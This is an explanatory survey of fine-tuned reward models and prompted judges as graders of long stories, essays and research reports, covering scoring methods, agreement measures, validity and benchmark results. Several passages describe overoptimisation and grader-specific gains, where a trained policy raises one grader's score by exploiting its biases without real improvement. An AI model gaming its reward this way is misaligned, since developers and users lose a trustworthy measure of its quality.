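# Fine-tuned reward models as graders of long texts: validity, agreement with human judgement and grader-specific gains

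## How a reward model grades a long text, and what its score can mean

A reward model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on records of which of two texts people preferred. It scores a new text or picks the better of two. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw text predictors into chat assistants. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to score well on those predictions, because no team of people could read every answer that training produces. For years most of these texts were short. Developers now also apply reward models to stories, essays and research reports of several thousand words, which can take half an hour to read carefully and on which two readers may still disagree.

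"Grader" is a broader term than "reward model" and covers any model that scores texts or chooses between them. It includes the prompted judge, a general language model that grades from written instructions without being fine-tuned for the job. These instructions often include a rubric, a list of explicit and sometimes weighted criteria. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the scores. Some hold that a grader trained on readers' choices picks up qualities that nobody has managed to write down as rules. Others expect a strong general model with a good rubric to do better. A third group is sceptical of both and doubts any score that a system has been heavily trained to raise.

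### From a pair of texts to a score

A reward model learns from pairs of texts that answer the same prompt, with a label recording which one people preferred. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained one grader on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from the LitBench dataset, where the story with more votes counts as preferred.

Turning such choices into scores requires a statistical model, and the usual one dates from 1952 and carries the names of Bradley and Terry. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two texts, then

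P(a reader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Suppose a grader gives one story 2.1 and another 1.3. The formula converts the difference of 0.8 to a 69% chance that a reader prefers the first story, whereas equal scores would give 50%.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the grader gave to the reader's choice. If the reader preferred the first story, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the reader preferred the second, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Each training step adjusts the network to raise the chosen text's score relative to the other's. The adjustment is proportional to the probability that the grader gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. To lower the loss over thousands of pairs, the network has to find features of the texts that account for the readers' choices.

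*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility. Only the difference between scores affects the fit, so scores of 102.1 and 101.3 fit the data exactly as well as 2.1 and 1.3. Software for training reward models therefore often includes an optional penalty that keeps the average score near zero; *reward trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's TRL library, recommends a weight of 0.01. Even with this penalty, a 2.1 for a detective story need not mean the same as a 2.1 for an essay on tax, because both texts in a pair normally answer the same prompt and the labels don't compare texts across prompts.

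Bradley and Terry's model is also an awkward fit for text. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that it developed around matches between players, and that preference data compares only a few of the possible pairs. A chess player's rating is based on many games, but a story may appear in a single comparison, so its score depends almost wholly on what the network has learned from other stories.

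The assumptions are also strong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who made them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* objects that real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the material is complex. If readers prefer story A to B for its prose, B to C for its plot and C to A for its ending, no three scores can reproduce their choices. A figure of 69% could mean that every reader leans slightly towards the first story, or that 69 in a hundred are sure it is better and the other 31 are equally sure of the opposite.

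### Graders that output a number and graders that write

A classifier reward model is a language model with an extra layer, the output head, on top. The network processes the prompt and the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the head converts the network's internal state into one number. The training data are usually pairs of texts with the better one marked, but can also be ratings. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted such heads to people's ratings of feedback on stories. Their scores for overall constructiveness correlated with human ratings at 0.43, against 0.38 for an ensemble of prompted judges. The difference is modest, and neither method did very well.

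A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output and writes its verdict as text. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes one way to turn that verdict into a number. The prompt contains two texts, the model must answer "A" or "B", and the score for A is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the token "A". *RMGAP* (2026) describes three other formats. In the first, the model answers whether a text is good, and the score is based on the probability of "YES". In the second, it gives the text a whole number from 1 to 10. In the third, it ranks four texts at once, and they receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. In the 1-to-10 format, a text gets a default score of 5 after three failed attempts to extract a number, so the score alone doesn't show whether the text was middling or the grading failed.

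Some generative reward models give only a verdict, and others write out their reasoning first. Raychev and colleagues trained both kinds. They trained the answer-only graders to imitate correct verdicts, and the reasoning graders by reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer. After a model has written reasoning that concludes "A", it may put nearly all its probability on that token whether A was slightly or much better. *RRC* (2026) reports this as one reason why generative reward models rank texts well but give poor numerical rewards.

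Scoring texts singly also takes less computation than comparing every pair. Sixteen drafts need 16 scores but 120 comparisons, or 240 if each pair appears in both orders, and each comparison involves two texts. Using both orders is worthwhile because a grader may favour whichever text comes first. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of graders for generated images, found that reversing the order often changed the verdict, especially in smaller models.

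However, single scores produce ties. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked general models to find the best of four long pieces of writing, once by scoring each piece and once by choosing among all four. Of the two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 was right 62.5% of the time by scoring and 78.1% by choosing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 36.9% and 72.2% of the time. Much of the gap arose because the models often gave several pieces the same score, and the benchmark counted any tie with the best piece as an error. A grader's format can also exclude it from a test. *CE-RM* (2026), for example, gives no results on RewardBench 2, a widely used test of short answers, for graders that can only compare pairs.

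### Long inputs and long outputs

"Long-context grading" covers two jobs that have little in common. In one, the grader must check an answer, which may be brief, against a long source. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *LongRM*, with sources of up to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. In the other, the text being graded is itself long. The chosen texts in Huang and colleagues' writing tasks average about 2,800 tokens, and most of the research reports that Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected in *DeepResearch RewardBench* run from 1,000 to 5,000. A grader may be able to find the one relevant paragraph in a long source but not judge whether a long story is coherent, or the reverse.

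Every grader has a maximum input length, and evaluators commonly cut off any text beyond it. Liu and colleagues cut the ends off reports that were too long for their classifier reward models. This affected under 1% of reports, and the end of such a report is mostly web addresses. Cutting a novella the same way would remove its ending, and a reader couldn't tell from the score that the ending was missing.

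Length limits can do more damage during training, where they are harder to notice. By default, the training libraries TRL and EasyDeL (*reward config*) drop examples longer than 1,024 tokens, about 750 English words. If a developer supplies a collection of long stories without changing this setting, the grader learns only from the shortest of them.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI wanted human feedback on summaries of whole books, mostly novels averaging over 100,000 words, but could not afford to have a rater read a book for each judgement. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they split each book into short sections. A version of GPT-3 summarised the sections, then summarised the joined summaries, and so on up to a summary of the book. At each level, raters compared two summaries of the same short input, and a reward model learned to predict the log odds of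 their choices. The summarising model was then trained against that reward model. They estimated that each data point would have cost over 50 times as much without the splitting.

To check the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. They agreed on the relative quality of model-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average they scored well below the human-written ones. During training, the raters and the reward model judged each summary only against its immediate input, never against the book, so they could miss errors that only the wider context would reveal. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues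 also worried that the method would miss themes that build up through details too small for any chapter summary. Splitting the books made feedback practical to collect, but the feedback no longer covered the work as a whole, which is much of what readers of long fiction care about.

### What people do with the scores

Reward models have three common uses. The simplest is scoring a benchmark, where a grader marks texts from several systems and the systems with higher average scores rank higher. Another is best-of-n selection, where a system writes n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Tang and colleagues did this with n = 2, then used the winning answers as training examples. The third is training another model with the reward model, as Wu and colleagues did.

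When a grader supplies the training reward, its verdicts repeatedly change the policy, which is the model that writes the texts. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and a grader compared them in both orders. The trainer discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. An update then made the policy more likely to produce the winning story and less likely to produce the losing one, and the updated policy wrote the next batch.

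A grader's errors matter more in some of these uses than in others. On a benchmark, random errors on single texts tend to average out over a thousand of them. Errors matter more in selection, because the draft with the highest score is often one that the grader happened to overrate. They matter most in training, because the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores well, including faults that the grader fails to penalise. If training goes far enough, the score keeps rising while true quality starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

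### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how often, or how closely, a grader's verdicts match human verdicts on the same texts. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a grader that guesses would score differently on each.

| Measure | What it captures | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in which the grader picks the preferred text | 50% |
| Best-of-n accuracy | Share of sets in which the grader puts the best text on top | 33% for three texts, 25% for four |
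| Full-ranking accuracy | Share of sets in which the grader's whole order is correct | 16.7% for three texts, 4.2% for four |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement on labels beyond what chance would produce | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | Similarity of two rankings | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely two sets of scores follow a straight line | 0 |

A grader can score worse than guessing. On Tang and colleagues' test, Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, a small grader from 2024, averaged 7.8%, where guessing would earn 37.5%. Tang and colleagues attribute the below-chance results to models failing to answer in the required format, so such a score doesn't indicate that a grader prefers worse texts.

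Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two labels are used equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so a grader that matches people 85% of the time has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.70. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 judges, equates 85% agreement on the chat benchmark MT-Bench with a kappa of only about 0.48. This implies chance agreement of about 71%, which happens when one label is much more common than the other. The paper attributes the gap between agreement and kappa to balanced labels, but balanced labels would make the gap smaller. The best judge in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

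*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) sets out the usual guidelines, under which a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 counts as moderate agreement and one above 0.8 as almost perfect. A better standard is how well people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of its five human experts. When readers of fiction reach a kappa of only 0.4 with each other, a grader that reaches 0.4 with them agrees about as well as another reader would.

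A constant offset does not change correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the example of a judge that marks everything 0.3 points too low, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. The offset does no harm when the judge is choosing among drafts, but it is a serious problem when a fixed pass mark decides the outcome. Kendall's tau measures only order. It is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so one swap between neighbours gives (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a study of relevance labels for search results, reports tau for the ranking of search systems separately from agreement on the labels, because a grader can do well on one and badly on the other.

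All this makes accuracy figures hard to compare across papers. For example, a grader that is right on 75% of pairs will find the best of four texts only about 42% of the time if its errors are independent, because it must prefer that text to each of three rivals (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42). The same grader can therefore look respectable on one test and poor on the other.

A reader also cannot use that formula to convert one figure into the other, because real errors are not independent. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the classifier reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% on pairs of reports and 67% on finding the best of four, where independence would predict 32%. A classifier gives each text one score, so if the best report scores high, it can beat all three others at once. GPT-4.1, which had to weigh the reports together, scored 92% on pairs but 58% on sets of four, well under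 the predicted 78%. There were only 33 sets of four, and both graders are 2025 models, so the exact values matter less than the fact that one scored above the prediction and the other below it. The labels in both Liu and colleagues' benchmark and Huang and colleagues' writing tasks also come largely from other language models, so "accuracy" there is partly agreement between models.

### Agreement, validity and grader-specific gains

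Even a perfect measurement of agreement would not show whether a score is valid. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, such as "these stories are better". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes the idea from the social sciences and lists several kinds of evidence for it. A valid score for stories would cover all the relevant qualities (pacing and character as well as clean sentences), rise and fall with other measures of story quality, and predict outcomes that should follow from quality, such as whether people finish reading.

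A grader can agree with people often and still have low validity. If the longer of two stories usually wins more votes, a grader that only counts words will agree with the voters quite often, but it will be useless for choosing between stories of equal length. Editing the texts can expose such a grader. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged (stability) and change when a small edit alters that quality (responsiveness). Across seven judges and four domains, stability was 0.945 and responsiveness was 0.319. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a grader that always returns the same verdict is perfectly stable.

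Validity also depends on what is being compared. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examines whether a judge's errors preserve, inflate or reverse a particular contrast. To see how a reversal can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems write 100 stories each, and readers approve 60 from the first and 55 from the second. The grader rejects 15 of the stories readers approved from the first system, perhaps because it underrates dialogue, and passes 5 that readers rejected from the second. It agrees with readers on 180 of the 200 stories, or 90%, but puts the second system ahead by 60 to 45.

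A grader-specific gain is a rise in one grader's score that other graders or human readers do not confirm. Suppose a team trains a story-writing policy against one grader, the training grader, and then compares new stories with old ones on 100 prompts. The training grader picks the new story 80 times, a reference grader not used in training or selection picks it 58 times, and human readers pick it 56 times. If the new stories were no better or worse than the old ones, the expected count would be 50. The gain is therefore 30 points with the training grader, 8 with the reference grader and 6 with the readers, so 22 to 24 points are specific to the training grader. With only 100 comparisons, the readers' 56 could be due to chance.

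One cause of such gains is a bias inherited from the grader's base model, the language model that was fine-tuned to make it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that all its training graders overrated responses to which their own base model assigned high probability. A policy from the same family can therefore score higher by writing text that is already probable for it, and a reference grader from that family may share the bias and wrongly confirm the gain. Reference graders also make other errors. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned theirs from Qwen3-32B, and it matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. They caution that this does not establish its reliability on what a policy writes after training.

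## The case for a grader trained on readers' preferences

People can often say which of two stories they liked more without being able to give a rule that would have predicted the choice. A rule that rewards surprise also rewards nonsense, and one that rewards plain sentences would mark down much celebrated fiction. Supporters of trained graders conclude that a model should learn the standard from what readers chose. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument. It holds that there can be no answer key because one prompt allows countless good stories, but that taste is not arbitrary, and it cites research from 1982 in which expert readers largely agreed when ranking prose and poetry. If readers agree without a written rule, a network may be able to learn whatever they are agreeing on. Fein and colleagues went further in a 2025 preprint, suggesting that aligning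 models with human creativity may amount to "curating a great reading list."

A trained grader also has practical advantages. It can be small enough to run on a laboratory's own machines, and it stays unchanged as long as someone keeps the file of its weights, whereas a company can change or withdraw the model behind a prompted judge. Fein and colleagues trained their smallest graders in about three hours and their largest in up to a day, on one machine with eight graphics processors. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter grader on the same data, with a single consumer graphics card, to score new stories.

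### Learning from Reddit votes

The LitBench data come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a prompt, others reply with stories and readers vote. Raw vote counts are a poor guide to which story readers preferred, because earlier stories have longer to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair of stories only if the one with more votes was posted later and the vote counts differed by at least 25%. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens.

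The pairs were still biased towards length, with the longer story winning 65% of the time. LitBench grouped them by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter winners were balanced. This left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. The test stories average only 550 words, so success on LitBench is weak evidence that a grader can judge a report ten times as long.

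The filtering made a large difference. Fein and colleagues trained small graders on two looser collections, of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy on the LitBench test levelled off at 65%. Without length balancing, it levelled off at 70%, and the grader usually picked the longer story.

On the full training set, the best classifier reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, matched the votes on 78% of test pairs. A generative reward model that answered only "A" or "B" did almost as well. The prompted judges were behind:

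| Grader | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Trained classifier (Llama, 8B) | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58.1% |

Training therefore added about 20 points to a model of this size. The comparison was also fair to the prompted judges, because Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts, some asking the judge to predict Reddit votes, and for each model family kept the one that was most accurate on 500 training pairs. A five-point lead on 2,480 pairs is too large to be luck. However, the prompted judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison does not show how a leading model of late 2026 would do.

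Two further results fit the idea that readers' taste is hard to put into words. Generative graders that gave only an answer improved little with size, so one with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as a larger one. And when Fein and colleagues trained graders to write out reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%. That drop may be due to the reasoning they were trained to imitate, which came from GPT-4.1, a model that judged only 70% of pairs correctly itself. By contrast, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that generative reward models that reasoned first reached 81.8% accuracy on 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for length and labelled by trained annotators, compared with 52.7% for classifiers.

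More recent open graders still score below the specialised ones on LitBench. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six general reward models in October 2026, which scored between 57% and 70%. It also trained graders on 60,000 pairs that mixed LitBench stories with code, mathematics, safety and general chat. The best of these, a 12-billion-parameter model, reached 69.6%, up from 67.0% before training. A broad grader trained on some of the Reddit pairs evidently cannot replace one trained only on them, which favours specialised graders if Reddit votes are the right target.

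### What a vote measures

Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes are a weak target because they may reflect social dynamics, humour, the time of posting or an author's existing reputation as well as the merit of the story. The rule about posting times removes one of these influences but doesn't address reputation. They add that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, so the labels reflect the consensus of that group.

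Fein and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a numerical representation of text into a few features that people can interpret, to find out what readers voted for. A simple model built on 32 such features predicted 61.2% of held-out choices. Stories tended to win if they dwelt on the protagonist's thoughts and feelings, referred to themselves as stories or had witty dialogue. They tended to lose if they stopped to explain an invented world. Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes reflect recognisable literary qualities and not just popularity.

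The evidence is only partly convincing. Of the representative features listed, sustained first-person narration has the largest effect in either direction, and it counts against a story. Many admired novels are written that way, so this looks more like the taste of a forum than a general standard. The features also leave much unexplained, since the trained grader reaches 78% and guessing would give 50%.

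The test cannot distinguish a grader that has learned the habits of r/WritingPrompts from one that has learned what makes a story good, because the test labels come from the same forum and passed through the same filters as the training labels. The 78% shows that a small model can predict the choices of later voters on the same forum. A broader claim would require the grader to work for other readers or on other kinds of text, and Fein and colleagues tested both.

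### New readers and other kinds of text

For the test with new readers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter classifier ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 raters, from a pool of 46 paid online raters in the United States and Britain, compared the classifier's top story with its bottom one. They chose the top story 56.4% of the time and the bottom one 43.6%. The preprint gave these figures as 57% and 41%, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

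This result favours the trained grader, but only slightly. The raters compared the stories that the grader ranked best and worst out of 64, and still preferred the worst more than 40% of the time. Forty pairs with 10 to 13 raters each give 400 to 520 judgements. The margin of error would be 4 to 5 points even if all of these were independent, which judgements of the same pair are not. The figure is also not directly comparable with the 78%, because a Reddit label pools many readers' votes into one winner, while here a pair whose raters split six to five contributes only 55%. Some of the shortfall must therefore be ordinary disagreement between readers, which no grader could remove.

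The results on other texts were worse. In an appendix, Fein and colleagues report running their best grader on five public tests of writing quality, some labelled by experts. Guessing would score 50% on these tests.

| Test | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47.2% |

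Fein and colleagues point out that these tests mostly compare edited drafts of model-written text, whereas LitBench compares whole stories by people. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the grader has limited uses. A developer who wants to pick the best of several drafts, or to train a policy as Raychev and colleagues did with graders built on LitBench, needs a grader that works on model-written text.

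### Longer stories and manufactured pairs

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) used texts closer to the length considered here, with training stories averaging about 2,800 words and test stories about 3,000. They argue that general reward models do not account for what people want from stories and that dedicated data would fix this. Their grader, StoryReward, has two 8-billion-parameter versions, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1.

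Readers' choices are scarce on this scale, so Xia and colleagues constructed most of their 93,729 pairs (a total they describe as roughly 100,000).

| Method | Preferred story | Rejected story | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readership | The more widely read of two similar human stories | The less widely read one | About 6,000 |
| Rewriting | A human story | A model's rewrite with deliberate flaws | About 30,000 |
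| Guided continuation | A model's story, written with access to a human author's text | A model's story, written without it | About 10,000 |
| Model comparison | The story that a larger model chose or wrote | The other story | The remainder, about 48,000 |

The readership pairs come from Douban, a Chinese website. Its stories do not share prompts, so GPT-4o wrote a premise that could have led to both stories in a pair. Only these pairs, about 6% of the total, record what readers chose. The others depend on assumptions, for instance that a human story is better than a model's reworking of it. Xia and colleagues checked that assumption on 20 samples. They used another 20 to check that access to the human text improves a continuation.

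Xia and colleagues turned to guided continuations after a simpler method failed. They first used the human stories as the preferred texts and model-written stories as the rejected ones, but the resulting grader scored below 30% on their test, barely better than guessing. They suspect that human and model prose differ so much on the surface that the grader learned to tell them apart without learning anything about quality. Having a model write both stories in a pair removes that shortcut, but it also moves the training data further from anything a reader chose.

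The test has 1,133 items, each with a premise and four stories, from which the grader must pick the best. Models wrote all four stories in 624 of the items. Four prompted judges ranked these stories, and human annotators ranked them afresh in the 230 items where the judges disagreed strongly. In the other 394, annotators checked the judges' combined ranking and kept it if they could not decide. The remaining 509 items each contain one human story and three by models. The human story is always the right answer in these items, because Xia and colleagues discarded the 91 in which annotators were unsure that it was the best.

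StoryReward-Qwen found the best story in 75.0% of items. GPT-4o was the best prompted judge at 66.3%, followed by Grok 3 at 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.8%. Existing classifier reward models did much worse, with the best at 49.7% and several below the 25% expected from guessing. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 75.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 24.3% to 61.4%. The Llama version still scored below GPT-4o and Grok 3, so training on the same data does not guarantee better results than prompted judges. As with LitBench, the prompted judges were models from 2024 and 2025.

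A grader that could only recognise human writing would score about 59% on this test, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, by getting all 509 mixed items right and guessing a quarter of the others correctly. StoryReward had 30,000 training pairs in which the human story was preferred, so some of its lead could come from recognising human writing. Xia and colleagues found a possible sign of this in the stories that StoryReward-Qwen picked, which had more very short and very long sentences than the correct answers did. They suggest that the grader may give higher scores for this human-like variation. StoryReward-Qwen must have learned more than this, since its 75% is well above 59%, but the test does not show how much of its lead over GPT-4o comes from better judgement of stories.

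The results also do not show that readers' choices were especially valuable as training data. Xia and colleagues replaced each kind of pair in turn with the same number of pairs in which a larger model's story beat a smaller model's. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points without the readership pairs, 2.2 without the guided continuations and 5.1 without the rewrites. The groups differ in size, but the loss was about 0.2 points per thousand pairs in all three. Per pair, real readership therefore contributed roughly as much as manufactured comparisons, although the 1.1-point drop amounts to a dozen items and could be chance.

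### Choosing among sixteen drafts

The better evidence for StoryReward comes from best-of-n selection, where people ranked the stories without help from a model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked every set of 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Xia and colleagues then had StoryReward and several other reward models each pick a story from every set, and compared the picks by their places in the human ranking. StoryReward's pick ranked lower in fewer than 30% of comparisons. In the rest, it ranked higher or both models picked the same story. This shows that StoryReward selects better than general reward models, but not how close its picks came to the top of the 16, which would matter to a developer paying for 16 drafts.

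In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues replaced the annotators with a prompted scoring method that is widely used for stories. The 16 stories now came from Llama 3.1 8B. StoryReward's picks scored an average of 2.72 for the Qwen version and 2.51 for the Llama version, compared with 2.24 to 2.36 for the picks of other reward models. Xia and colleagues had first tried the scoring method on their own test, where it was right 94% of the time when models had written all the stories but only 54% of the time when a person had written the best one.

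The 54% strongly supports training on human writing. It suggests that a common way of prompting a judge undervalues human stories, and a policy trained against such a judge would get little reward for writing like a person. Xia and colleagues report the same tendency in existing reward models. But the 94% is a problem for their case. StoryReward's accuracy over the whole test was 75%, and they acknowledge that it lagged where all the stories were model-written and often similar in quality. Best-of-n selection involves the same conditions, and a prompted method seems to have done better there. Part of its advantage may be circular, since the labels for most of those items began as the verdicts of other prompted judges.

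### A critic trained on another model's scores

Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *WritingBench*, trained a grader mainly because it would be cheaper than prompting a large model to judge. Their benchmark covers 100 kinds of writing, from legal opinions to novels, and for each task a language model writes five criteria with a scoring guide. The grader, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters called the critic, reads the task, the response and one criterion, and returns a score from 1 to 10 with a written justification. The final score is the average over the five criteria.

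The critic therefore supports only the practical half of the case. It grades by explicit rules and was not trained on readers' judgements. The preprint describes 50,000 training examples collected with language models. For the version published later that year, Wu, Mei and colleagues used about 155,000 examples, all scored by Claude 3.7. A critic trained this way can be cheaper than the judge it imitates, but it has no independent information about what people like.

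The critic did imitate well. Five annotators with training in linguistics compared pairs of responses to 300 tasks, and the critic agreed with them 83% of the time, or 84% in the published version. Prompted with the same criteria, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed 87% of the time and ChatGPT-4o 79%. A difference of four points on 300 tasks could be due to chance, so the critic was roughly as good as these far larger models. However, the tasks and criteria in its training data came from WritingBench itself, and many of the responses came from the models it would later rank, so its agreement with people could be lower on new kinds of task.

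Wu, Mei and colleagues also used the critic to select the better half of 24,000 training texts, then fine-tuned two small models on that half. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.35 to 8.49 on WritingBench, compared with 8.45 when trained on all 24,000 texts. On a second benchmark, both versions scored 4.65. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the training texts, and selecting them with the critic did little more than shorten training.

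WritingBench also shows that a trained grader's scores are not completely fixed or repeatable. Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training, scored 6.35 in the preprint and 4.42 in the published version because both the critic and the tasks had changed. Even with the same version of the critic, a system's scores varied slightly between runs, with a standard deviation of up to about 0.1. Comparing a new system with an old score therefore requires the same critic, tasks and settings that produced the old score.

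## The case for general models that grade from instructions and rubrics

A small reward model has only its base model's knowledge and whatever its training pairs added. That may be enough to predict votes on a short story. A research report on sovereign wealth funds is harder to grade, because the grader must judge whether the figures are plausible, whether the analysis answers the question and what the author left out. Supporters of prompted judges argue that a large general model has the knowledge and reasoning to do this. A developer can also adapt it to a new kind of text by rewriting the instructions instead of collecting thousands of labels. Some supporters doubt that ordinary readers' choices are a good standard. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward model trained on non-experts' rankings is limited by the non-experts' judgement, so it is least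 able to recognise expert writing.

A rubric also shows where a score came from, because a judge can mark each criterion separately. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) breaks down scores for Korean essays by criterion. Essays by language models scored 18.35 points higher than those by students, and 44.7% of that lead came from two formal criteria on which scores were close to the maximum. Readers agreed well on total scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the correlation was only 0.41 for creativity and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Anyone who saw only the totals would overestimate how far readers agreed that the models wrote better Korean.

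### A test on research reports

Liu and colleagues compared both kinds of grader on reports written by AI research agents and by language models with web search. Their benchmark has 331 comparisons covering 866 reports: 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in a set answer the same question and differ in length by no more than 10%, not counting web addresses, so a grader gains little by picking the longest. Liu and colleagues also left out sets with widely differing quality scores.

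| Grader | Type | Overall | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 78.9% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Prompted judge | 77.8% | 81.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 71.3% | 91.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted judge | 64.4% | 80.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | Classifier | 63.8% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Small generative reward model | 36.4% | 50.3% | 18.2% |

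The overall score averages accuracy on pairs, on finding the best report in larger sets and on ranking those sets in full. Guessing would score about 32%. All seven large prompted models scored higher overall than every classifier, though DeepSeek-V3 led by less than a point. Their advantage was clearest on pairs, but in the few sets of four, the best classifier found the best report more often than GPT-4.1 did. Prometheus 2, a model fine-tuned for grading, also produces written verdicts but did little better than guessing, so written verdicts alone do not explain the large models' lead.

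None of the classifiers had been trained specifically for research reports, so the benchmark does not show how a specialised classifier would compare with general models. Specialised training helped a great deal in Xia and colleagues' story tests, and it might narrow the gap here. Classifiers also do well on Long-form RewardBench, which covers other kinds of long output. However, the prompted judges in the table were all models from 2025, and their successors may be better.

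The prompted judges' accuracy on pairs also fell by 24.8 points on average when they scored each report alone instead of comparing the two side by side. Qwen3-235B Instruct dropped to 52.5% and DeepSeek-V3 to 50.6%, well below the best classifier's 66.3%. The judges' scores clustered at 80 and 85, which produced many ties, as in Huang and colleagues' tests. The classifier may therefore be a better choice for a developer who needs one score per text. However, when the judges compared reports side by side, changing the order of the reports changed accuracy by up to 7 points.

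### Labels that began as model scores

The answers treated as correct in this benchmark began as scores from other language models. Liu and colleagues took their questions from two existing collections, each with its own grading method. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes weighted criteria for each question and applies them to both the report and a reference report. The score is the report's points divided by the two reports' combined points, so 50% means that the report scored the same as the reference. In the other, experts in AI research wrote a list of weighted items for each question, and o3-mini marks whether the report covers each item.

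One question in the second collection was whether reinforcement learning or distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) improves small language models more. Its items have a total weight of 18. One report covered items worth 10 and scored 0.56, and another covered items worth 6 and scored 0.33. A grader was correct if it preferred the first report.

A prompted judge could therefore do well because its judgements resemble those of the models that produced the labels. Liu and colleagues give three replies to this objection. First, neither of the main labelling models was among the graders tested, although GPT-4.1 had scored some reports at an early stage. Second, people checked the labels. Third, the classifiers, which share no architecture or training data with the labelling models, kept a consistent order across pairs and larger sets.

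The reply about the labelling models is weaker than it looks, because the top grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, two Qwen3 models scored within about a point of it, so a shared family cannot explain the whole lead over classifiers. The consistent order of the classifiers is little evidence for either side, because the dispute is about the gap in scores between classifiers and prompted judges.

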